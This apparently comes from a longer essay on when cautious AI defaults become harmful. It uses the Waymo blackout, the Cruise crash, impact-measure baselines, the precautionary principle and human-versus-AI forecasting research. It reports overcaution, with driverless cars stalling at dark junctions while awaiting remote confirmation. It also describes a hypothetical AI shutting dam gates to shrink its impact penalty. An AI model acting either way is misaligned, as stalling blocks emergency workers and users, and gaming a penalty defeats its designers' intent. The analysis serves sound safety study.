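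The hard part is choosing ρ. A record from a calm period suggests a low ρ, which gives little protection if an action's value drops by 0.40 in a single month. Economists had the same difficulty in March 2020, when the shock was far larger than anything in their data. Setting ρ to 0.40 would cover a drop of 0.40, but both actions in the example would then score below zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either to its fallback.

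## When doing less is the dangerous choice

Every cautious design needs a fallback for when the AI will not follow its usual policy. The AI might stop, wait, ask a person, or do whatever people did last time. These are also actions, and designers judged them safe based on past conditions, so they can go out of date, just as the confidence bound on a familiar action can. If a hospital's AI follows precedent and responds to a new disease by reordering last year's medicines, patients may die.

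A cautious fallback does more harm when many AI systems share it. One AI that stops and waits delays its user, but a thousand that stop together can get in the way of the people who would have helped them. AI companies warn their models against overcaution mainly because it makes them less useful. Critics of cautious defaults add that overcaution can be as dangerous as recklessness.

### What waiting costs

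Suppose an AI can take an action that gains 10 with a probability of 0.9 and loses 100 otherwise (all figures in this example are invented). The expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

The AI can instead wait for three periods, after which the opportunity has passed. If waiting loses nothing, it is worth 0, and the AI should wait. If each period of waiting loses 1 point, waiting is worth −3, and acting is better even though it loses points on average. The two options are equal when each period loses a third of a point. A designer who tested the AI when each period lost 0.1 points would have been right to make waiting the default, but that default can become wrong if the loss per period grows, even if the action itself stays the same.

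Waiting is worth much more if it brings an answer. Suppose the AI asks a person who knows whether the action would succeed, and the answer arrives in each period with probability q. The AI will gain 10 in nine cases out of ten and avoid the loss in the tenth, so the answer is worth 9. The average wait is 1/q periods, which makes asking worth

9 − 1/q

The value of asking is 7 when q = 0.5, which is better than acting at once, but it falls to −11 when q = 0.05, which is worse. Asking is the better choice only while q is above 0.1. An AI that had always received prompt answers would have learned that asking was its best option, and this would stay true until too many other AIs asked at the same time.

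### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and stayed where it was until somebody answered.

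Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that this caused no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or recall them to their depots.

A system with plenty of staff can fail this way. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours on average, making 400 requests an hour, and the staff can answer 600. If the cars ask independently, the hourly total will rarely be far from 400, so the staffing looks ample. Then a blackout triples the requests to 1,200 an hour. After two hours the staff have received 2,400 requests and answered 1,200, so a car that asks now has 1,200 requests ahead of it and must wait two hours. Even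 if requests then drop to 300 an hour, the backlog takes another four hours to clear.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor systems for sorting requests could make such delays keep growing. Some of the taxis were blocking one another, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith presented this as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough detail to test it.

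The backlog also affected the people trying to clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way of firefighters arriving at the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes it missed many others, but says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

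Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have confused stops with cars when it referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. The city's records support him on the timing, since dispatchers began calling Waymo at about 3 p.m. But suspending service did not clear the streets quickly. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., probably because cars still had to get through dark junctions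 to reach a depot or a parking space. The distinction between software and management is also less clear than Koopman suggests, because the cars were designed to wait for an answer.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it was starting out, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In 2025 it was on course to provide more than three times as many rides as in 2024. The fleet's growth helped make an old precaution dangerous, a form of self-induced shift. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

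No regulator appears to have published a finding on what went wrong. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 but would not disclose how many remote workers it had for each car. In April, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds. Companies must also direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV had issued a first draft of the rules in 2024, so they were not simply a reaction to the blackout.

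CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that driverless cars stalled in traffic again during the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Tow trucks got stuck in the same jam, and removing some of the cars took three to four hours.

### When pulling over is worse than staying still

Requiring cars to clear the road whenever they are unsure would not be safe either. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over.

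The Cruise car should have stayed still after the crash, although pulling over is usually considerate and would have helped at many of the junctions left dark by the blackout. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard, and he doubts that a car should count as highly automated if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Such a standard would discourage stops like those in the blackout, but it would not have been enough in the Cruise crash, because the right fallback there depended on a fact that the car had got wrong.

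### Less impact than what?

Some researchers try to make caution more precise by penalising an AI for its effects on the world. Such an impact measure gives each action a score of

reward − λ × (difference between the resulting world and a baseline world)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The designers have to choose the baseline. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared three choices in a 2018 paper on side effects: the world as it was at the start, the world as it would be if the AI had never acted, and the world as it would be if the AI did nothing from now on. They called the last one "stepwise inaction".

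If nothing else moves, doing nothing gets no penalty under any of them. They differ when the world is changing anyway. Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The water is at level 50 and rain will raise it to 90 overnight, which would flood a town. Opening the gates would hold it at 70. Taking the water level as the measure of difference, the penalties before multiplying by λ are:

| Baseline | Level in the baseline | Penalty for opening the gates | Penalty for keeping them shut |
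|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Inaction | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 90 | 20 | 0 |

The starting-state baseline gives the AI a reason to save the town, but only because the change happened to be bad. If engineers were filling the reservoir for the dry season, the same AI would have a reason to drain it. In one test world that Krakovna and colleagues used, this baseline gave an agent a reason to take sushi off a conveyor belt before it reached the person who would eat it.

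Both inaction baselines count the rescue as impact. The AI will still open the gates if its reward for protecting the town is large enough, but its designers must have thought to include that reward. The next morning, an AI using plain inaction is still comparing the world with one where the town flooded, so once it has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by shutting the gates and letting the water rise. Stepwise inaction removes this incentive, but doing nothing now means leaving the gates open, so the AI has no reason to close them before the town loses its water supply.

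Alex Turner's measure, which penalises changes in what an AI can achieve, uses stepwise inaction. That seems the best of the three baselines for most purposes, but in a world that AI is transforming, it would lead the AI to accept whatever is already under way, including the effects of its own earlier actions. A starting-state baseline would make the AI resist welcome and unwelcome changes alike. Plain inaction would require the AI to work out what the world would be like without it, which becomes harder with every year of use.

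### Does precaution forbid everything?

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, people should not do something that might cause serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that this forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator who delays a new medicine protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, often the familiar ones.

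Pessimistic agents have the same problem. If an agent's world-models include one where crossing a dark junction causes a collision and another where stopping there blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, both choices have terrible worst cases. The agent can break the tie only by judging which outcome is more likely, and worst-case reasoning was supposed to avoid that judgment.

Defenders of precaution reply that they don't hold the strong version. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would choose the option with the best worst case only when reliable probabilities are missing, the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes, and people care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.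 Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, requires that a precautionary principle not recommend a measure it would also forbid. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes and thinks it can be worth paying to avoid irreversible harm.

These versions give usable advice. Gardiner's conditions would support a laboratory AI that refuses to make a compound with no known relatives, as long as the laboratory can do without it. They would not support a fleet of taxis waiting at dark junctions, because waiting did not guarantee a tolerable outcome. Steel's test also rules out always waiting, because if a slight chance of hitting somebody forbade crossing, a slight chance of trapping an ambulance would also forbid waiting. But both tests require designers to know how bad the fallback could be, and in a changing world that can be what they are least sure of.

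### Better ways to hold back

People who favour caution can accept these objections and choose their fallbacks more carefully, for example by matching them to the setting. A car with somebody underneath it should stay still, while a car at a dark junction should cross or pull over to the kerb. This works when designers can list the important settings and the AI can tell which one it is in. Cruise's car misjudged its setting and so chose the wrong fallback.

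Refusing to start a trip usually does less harm than abandoning it in the middle of the road. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo tracked a storm in advance, reduced its fleet and then paused its service. At least two cars still got stuck on or near flooded streets. Pausing service in advance depends on a forecast, which Waymo didn't have for the blackout.

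Staged commitment means starting small and expanding as good results come in. It works if the harm shows up soon and at a small scale. A few remote workers can sort out fifty waiting cars in minutes, so a successful trial with fifty is weak evidence about how eight hundred would do. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A company could also simulate a surge of requests before each expansion.

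A reversible trial limits the damage from a mistake. The finance ministry could raise the tax on capital income in one region for a year before deciding whether to extend it. But people may respond differently to a measure they expect to end, as Lucas found with temporary tax credits. Owners who move their money abroad during the trial also may not bring it back when it ends. Trials are more reliable for physical questions, such as how stable a chemical is.

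The most direct remedy for overload is extra staff, and Cummings wants the government to ensure that companies have backup remote staff. In the invented example, Waymo would need to double its staff to keep up with 1,200 requests an hour, and two-thirds of the enlarged staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Sharing staff between cities would be cheaper and could work during a local blackout, but not if a software fault stopped cars in every city at once. Sorting requests by urgency costs even less. If 100 of the waiting cars were blocking emergency routes, the existing staff could answer all 100 in ten minutes by dealing with them first.

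A time limit keeps an AI from waiting indefinitely for help that never comes. In the act-or-wait example, the AI should stop waiting once the chance of an answer in the next period falls below 10% and seems unlikely to recover. What it does next matters as much as the limit. A taxi that has waited two minutes might look for a place to pull over, but an agent managing a company's records should never delete them because nobody replied. Time limits work best when there is a second option that is tolerable and easy to undo. Otherwise, a surge of requests would cause many time limits to expire at once, leading to risky actions when people are least able to intervene.

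### Signs that a default has stopped being safe

The plainest evidence would be how often a human answer changes what the AI does. Suppose remote workers approve 998 of every 1,000 requests to cross and stop two crossings that would each have done 100 units of harm. Asking then prevents 200 units of harm. If each wait does 0.1 units of harm, the waits do 100 in total and asking is worthwhile. If traffic or slower answers raise the harm per wait to 1, the total is 1,000, and asking by default does five times as much harm as it prevents. The company should break these figures down by type of junction, because asking may still be worthwhile where workers often say no. It would also need to check that the workers were looking before they answered.

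Companies tend to record more about what happens when an AI acts than about what happens to other people when it waits. California's new rules help a little by requiring companies to report how long an immobilised car blocked a lane, whether it obstructed emergency workers, and whether several of their cars stopped together. The last item could reveal shared failures that don't show up in an average. But the rules count a car as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, so more than 96% of the long stops in the blackout would go unreported, however much traffic they held up.

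Small failures can warn of larger ones. SFMTA says that on 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. This was evidence that the company's human support was already failing under much less pressure than during the blackout, and a regulator could have responded by testing that support before the fleet grew.

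Evidence that a default is too cautious doesn't show how much caution to remove. In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. There is no evidence that making the cars more decisive in blackouts caused these errors, but they show that the same system can hesitate too much in one unfamiliar situation and too little in another. Designers therefore need to test each fallback in the situations where the AI will use it.

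## Whether people judge unprecedented situations better than AI advisers

In most cautious designs, the AI refers the hardest decisions to a person. This helps only if somebody is free to answer, which wasn't always true in the San Francisco blackout, and if that person judges the new situation better than the AI would.

There are good reasons to hope that people judge unprecedented situations better than AI advisers. People can reason from causes, as Instacart's engineers did when they understood why toilet paper was disappearing. They can notice a fact that nobody thought to give the AI, and they are held responsible for the result. But psychologists have been comparing expert judgment with simple formulas for seventy years, and the experts have rarely done better.

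### The professor with the broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the experts' information but were more accurate in almost every case. A later review of 136 studies, which Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein discuss in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), found that formulas did better in 63 and experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65.

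Meehl knew that a formula could miss something obvious. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data. An unprecedented situation is an extreme case because it can't be in the data at all.

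Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it, and usually do worse than if they had followed it. Similarly, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that at companies that tested job applicants, managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner.

Suppose a formula answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. In 20 of its 200 errors, there is a clear "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula doesn't take into account. A person who overrules the formula only in those 20 cases raises the score to 820. But if the same person also overrules it in 100 cases that merely feel special, and the formula was right in 80 of them, the score falls to 760. If the world then changes so that the formula is right in only 40 of those 100 cases, overruling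 it in them adds 20 correct answers instead of losing 60. The habit of overruling formulas in cases that feel special, which made people less accurate than formulas in a stable world, could therefore make them more accurate when the world changes, but only where the formula has become wrong more often than right.

People also compare less favourably with language models than with Meehl's formula. The formula had a fixed list of inputs, but a language model that reads about the broken leg can take it into account. Most of the information that only people still have is unwritten, such as a colleague's limp or a rumour on the factory floor.

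### What intuition needs

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. After several years of discussion, they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

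Nursing newborn babies in intensive care meets both conditions. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, using signs that were not all in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition, and experts did no better at it than newspaper readers.

An unprecedented situation fails the second condition by definition, because nobody has practised in it or received feedback from it. It may also fail the first, which requires regularity. A new compound still follows regular physics, but if AI has changed what a tailored job application means, a cue that an employer learned over twenty years is no longer reliable. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage. The hundreds of fires they have fought could not have taught them how long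 this building would stand.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. Like the property website that doubled prices, he could have pointed to an excellent record, but he checked patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease.

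Klein emphasises that real experts often notice when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern, and then stop to look for the true explanation. Kahneman and Klein think experts are much better at this than at telling which of their own intuitions are sound, so an expert's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. An expert might correctly recognise that a situation is new and still be wrong about what to do next.

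Their account also explains why formulas are usually more accurate than people. In one study, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. A formula built to imitate a clinician was nearly always more accurate than that clinician, because it applied the same method without lapses. This consistency is an advantage only while the method works. One of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for relying on an algorithm is therefore that changing circumstances are unlikely to make it obsolete, and they want people to keep watching for such changes.

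### How people did when the situation was new

For *How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020 to predict four numbers about the size of the pandemic at the end of the year. Each person also gave a range for each number that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true number. If the experts had been well calibrated, about three of their four ranges would have contained the true number, but on average only 1.8 did. The experts badly underestimated the size of the pandemic, and the public did worse.

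Superforecasters, who earned the title by forecasting unusually well in tournaments, also had trouble. According to Scott Alexander's essay *A Failure, but Not of Prediction*, on 20 February 2020 they gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases a month later, and the count did pass 200,000 by then.

People did better once the pandemic was under way. Bosse and colleagues (2022) compared forecasts by a crowd of researchers and volunteers with those from a combination of computer models in Germany and Poland during the first winter. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11% lower than the models' for cases but 26% higher for deaths, probably because deaths follow recorded cases fairly regularly, which suits a model, while cases depend on how people and governments react.

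Experts have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. In 2026, the institute concluded that the median expert was probably still underestimating progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, the median forecast was 14% and the result was 33%. This gap may exaggerate how wrong the experts were about AI in general, because it comes from a single test and scores can depend on the tools and number of attempts a model gets.

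AI forecasters made similar mistakes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay based partly on conversations with researchers at the institute, notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. One explanation it gives is that progress in different areas of AI tends to happen at the same time, so many wrong forecasts may reflect a single piece of bad luck. Another is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works badly when the pace of change is itself changing. The second explanation is more worrying for the finance ministry and the chemistry laboratory, because it would apply to anything that AI speeds up.

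### How AI does

ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half its questions come from regular data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment about one-off events.

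However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts. But the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round this autumn.

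The market questions may also test judgment less than they seem to, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's own probability for each question. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating that probability would score about 71 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market's probability, and none did clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. The institute's own basic models scored 68.1 with the market's probability and 51.5 without it.

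Direct competitions avoid the problem of old human forecasts. From January to April 2026, Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points, which could easily have been chance. They had won by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions looked only four months ahead.

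### Why winning tournaments is weak evidence here

None of these results are broken down by how unusual each question was. Metaculus found that the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better on numerical ones, though it warns that the samples are small.

Dominus comes closer by sorting questions by how certain the market was. Relative to the market, the average entry did best where the market was least certain. But uncertain questions are often familiar ones, such as who will win a close election. An unprecedented event is more likely to be given almost no chance, as the superforecasters gave 200,000 COVID-19 cases. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a probability within five points of 0% or 100%. A few of those may be about future shocks, but most are settled, and an average doesn't distinguish between the two.

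A forecaster can even win a tournament while missing every shock. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 5 of 100 questions are about shocks that do happen, and the events in the other 95 do not happen. One forecaster answers 5% to every question. Another answers 75% for each shock and 25% for everything else. The first forecaster wins, with a score of 0.0475 against 0.0625.

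| Forecaster | Score if 5 in 100 are shocks | Score if 20 in 100 are shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5% | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| Sees every shock coming | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

A forecaster who favours the status quo can win an ordinary tournament without foreseeing a single shock, but will lose badly once shocks are common. Metaculus builds something like this approach into its own bots, instructing them to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for a tournament, but a finance ministry could not rely on it if AI were remaking the economy.

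Most questions also resolve within months. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the questions resolved so far were mainly short-term and data-series ones. In tests that use past events, the way people write the questions can give away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reported that a simple classifier trained to look for such shortcuts got 55% right on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site, when guessing would have got 50%.

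Advisers, however, usually face conditional questions. The ministry also wants to know what revenue will be if the tax rises. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still considered them worse than the best people.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment but that AI makes up for it with research. An AI can do in half an hour what would take a person a week, and can base nearly every step on how often similar things have happened. If so, its advantage should shrink where nothing similar has happened. It wouldn't disappear, because even a new situation has familiar parts, such as the way a new disease spreads from person to person.

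AI systems can also be too quick to treat new events as exceptions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving language models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and harmed them in others, partly because they gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, claims that its superforecasters are better at resisting this. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets concluded that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. The company chose this example itself, so it is weak evidence for the claim, but it does show that good judgment in a crisis sometimes means deciding that less has changed than most people think.

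### Deciding together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) to test whether a person with an AI adviser does better than either alone. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision.

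Combining people and AI worked better when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69% because people overruled the AI when they shouldn't have. People who know a subject well seem to be better at knowing when to trust the AI.

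All of these experiments used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could work out afterwards whether the person or the AI was better. In an unprecedented situation nobody knows which is better, so the choice is between combining their judgments and gambling on one of them. Combining them might then be sensible if it does only slightly worse than the better partner and avoids the worse one's largest mistakes.

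Having people judge an AI's advice works only if they reject bad advice, and they often don't. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI, including how to check its answers. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients using ChatGPT's recommendations, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

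People may also lose the skill they need to judge unprecedented situations. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

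Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who used the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. In the long run, this failure to learn matters more than the doctors' mistakes. If people learn a job mainly by supervising an AI, there may eventually be no experts left who can notice that a case fits no familiar pattern.

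### When human values are out of their depth

Even if people understood a new situation perfectly, they might not know what they wanted. Wei Dai suggests that human values may be like image classifiers, which can recognise ordinary photographs but still give an absurd answer after a tiny change to one. He suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and would often behave badly in the situations around it.

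Suppose someone could make a thousand digital copies of themselves, each with the same memories and opinions. "One person, one vote" could mean one vote in total or one for each copy, and most people's sense of fairness didn't develop to handle such a case. If an AI sincerely trying to follow voters' wishes asked them, they would give an answer, but it might depend on how the AI phrased the question. AI could also create such questions faster than societies have ever had to settle them.

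Rohin Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it looked. He agreed that people's quick intuitions about value would be horribly wrong outside their current surroundings. But people can also reason explicitly, and he thought this should let them detect when their intuitions can't handle a case. Explicit reasoning has already worked in environments very different from the one humans evolved in.

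Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree, but he gave several reasons for not relying on this. Both can be wrong in the same direction, for instance when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He cited Nazism and cults as cases where people had already exploited such weaknesses, and expected AI to be better at finding them. Feeling confused about one's values also doesn't show what to do next. Shah conceded that an extremely persuasive but wrong argument could mislead reasoning the way an altered photograph misleads an image classifier.

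Psychology gives Dai some support. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half the students at top American universities say that the ball costs 10 cents, though a moment's checking would show that it costs 5. So people can miss mistakes they are able to catch, even in a sum with a definite answer. Shah is probably right that careful people, given time, can recognise many situations where their values don't lead to a clear answer. But they wouldn't have that time if an AI handed them a decision and expected a reply within the hour.

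### Ways to divide the decision

Usually, the AI recommends an action and a person decides whether to approve it. This takes little effort, but the person sees the AI's answer before forming their own. Kahneman and Klein describe how an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it. If one group first considers whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group does the same with $30,000, their later estimates of the average price can differ by as much as $35,000. A plausible recommendation from an AI should influence people's judgment at least as strongly.

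People can avoid this by writing down their own judgment before seeing the AI's. A large disagreement then signals a possible problem, even if the AI hasn't noticed that its own judgment no longer applies. This takes more time, so it makes sense mainly for large or irreversible decisions. It also works less well if the person's opinion comes from another AI trained on the same data.

When a person disagrees with an AI because of a particular fact, they can often give the AI that fact instead of overruling its answer. Someone who knows about the professor's leg can mention it and ask for a new forecast. This keeps the AI's consistency and adds the information it was missing. If the new forecast still has the professor going to the cinema, the person has a reason to doubt the AI's judgment. Organisations could also require a written reason for every override and later check which kinds of reasons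 turned out to be good. But people can't always put their reasons into words. The nurses who spotted infections couldn't at first explain how they did it, and requiring a reason might have stopped them from speaking up.

Another option is to have the AI estimate consequences while people choose the aims. This suits the tax example, where the AI can estimate how much revenue a rate would raise and the minister can decide who should pay. It works less well for the election law, because deciding what counts as a "message" requires knowing both what the campaign is doing and what the law is for.

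Kahneman and Klein recommend a method that helps teams notice possibilities nobody has listed. Before starting a project, the team members imagine that the project has already failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. An AI could take part, but the team should see its list last, so that it doesn't replace the members' own lists.

### An experiment on who should decide

The cheapest useful study would add one step to existing forecasting tournaments. Before each question resolves, independent judges would rate how unprecedented the situation is. Researchers could then compare how well people and AI forecast the most unusual situations, though collecting enough of them might take years.

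A quicker test could use a game. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. People and AI systems could play under the normal rules until they were good at it. Researchers would then make changes to some games that look dramatic but don't affect anything important. In other games, they would change a rule without announcing it, for instance so that trade with a neighbour starts to weaken a city. They would randomly assign each decision to an AI, a person, or an AI whose choices a person can veto, and give all three the same information and time. Replaying the game with the other choices would show which decisions were right.

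Suppose the results were as follows:

| Who decides | Right under familiar rules | Right after a rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 40% |
| Person alone | 75% | 60% |
| AI, with a human veto | 88% | 60% |

The AI should then decide alone if fewer than about 9% of decisions involve a changed rule, and a person should have a veto if more do. If errors after a rule change were ten times as bad, the veto would be worthwhile at about 1%. Whether a person should have a veto would therefore depend on how fast the world was changing, and a company that decided this in a year of little change would have to revisit the decision.

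The researchers should repeat the experiment with people who learned the game by supervising an AI. If these people used their veto to correct far fewer mistakes than people who learned by playing, then keeping a person in charge would not protect anyone for long unless that person also kept practising without the AI. The game could not test Dai's worry because it has a score, whereas in the hardest unprecedented decisions people no longer agree on what should count as winning.
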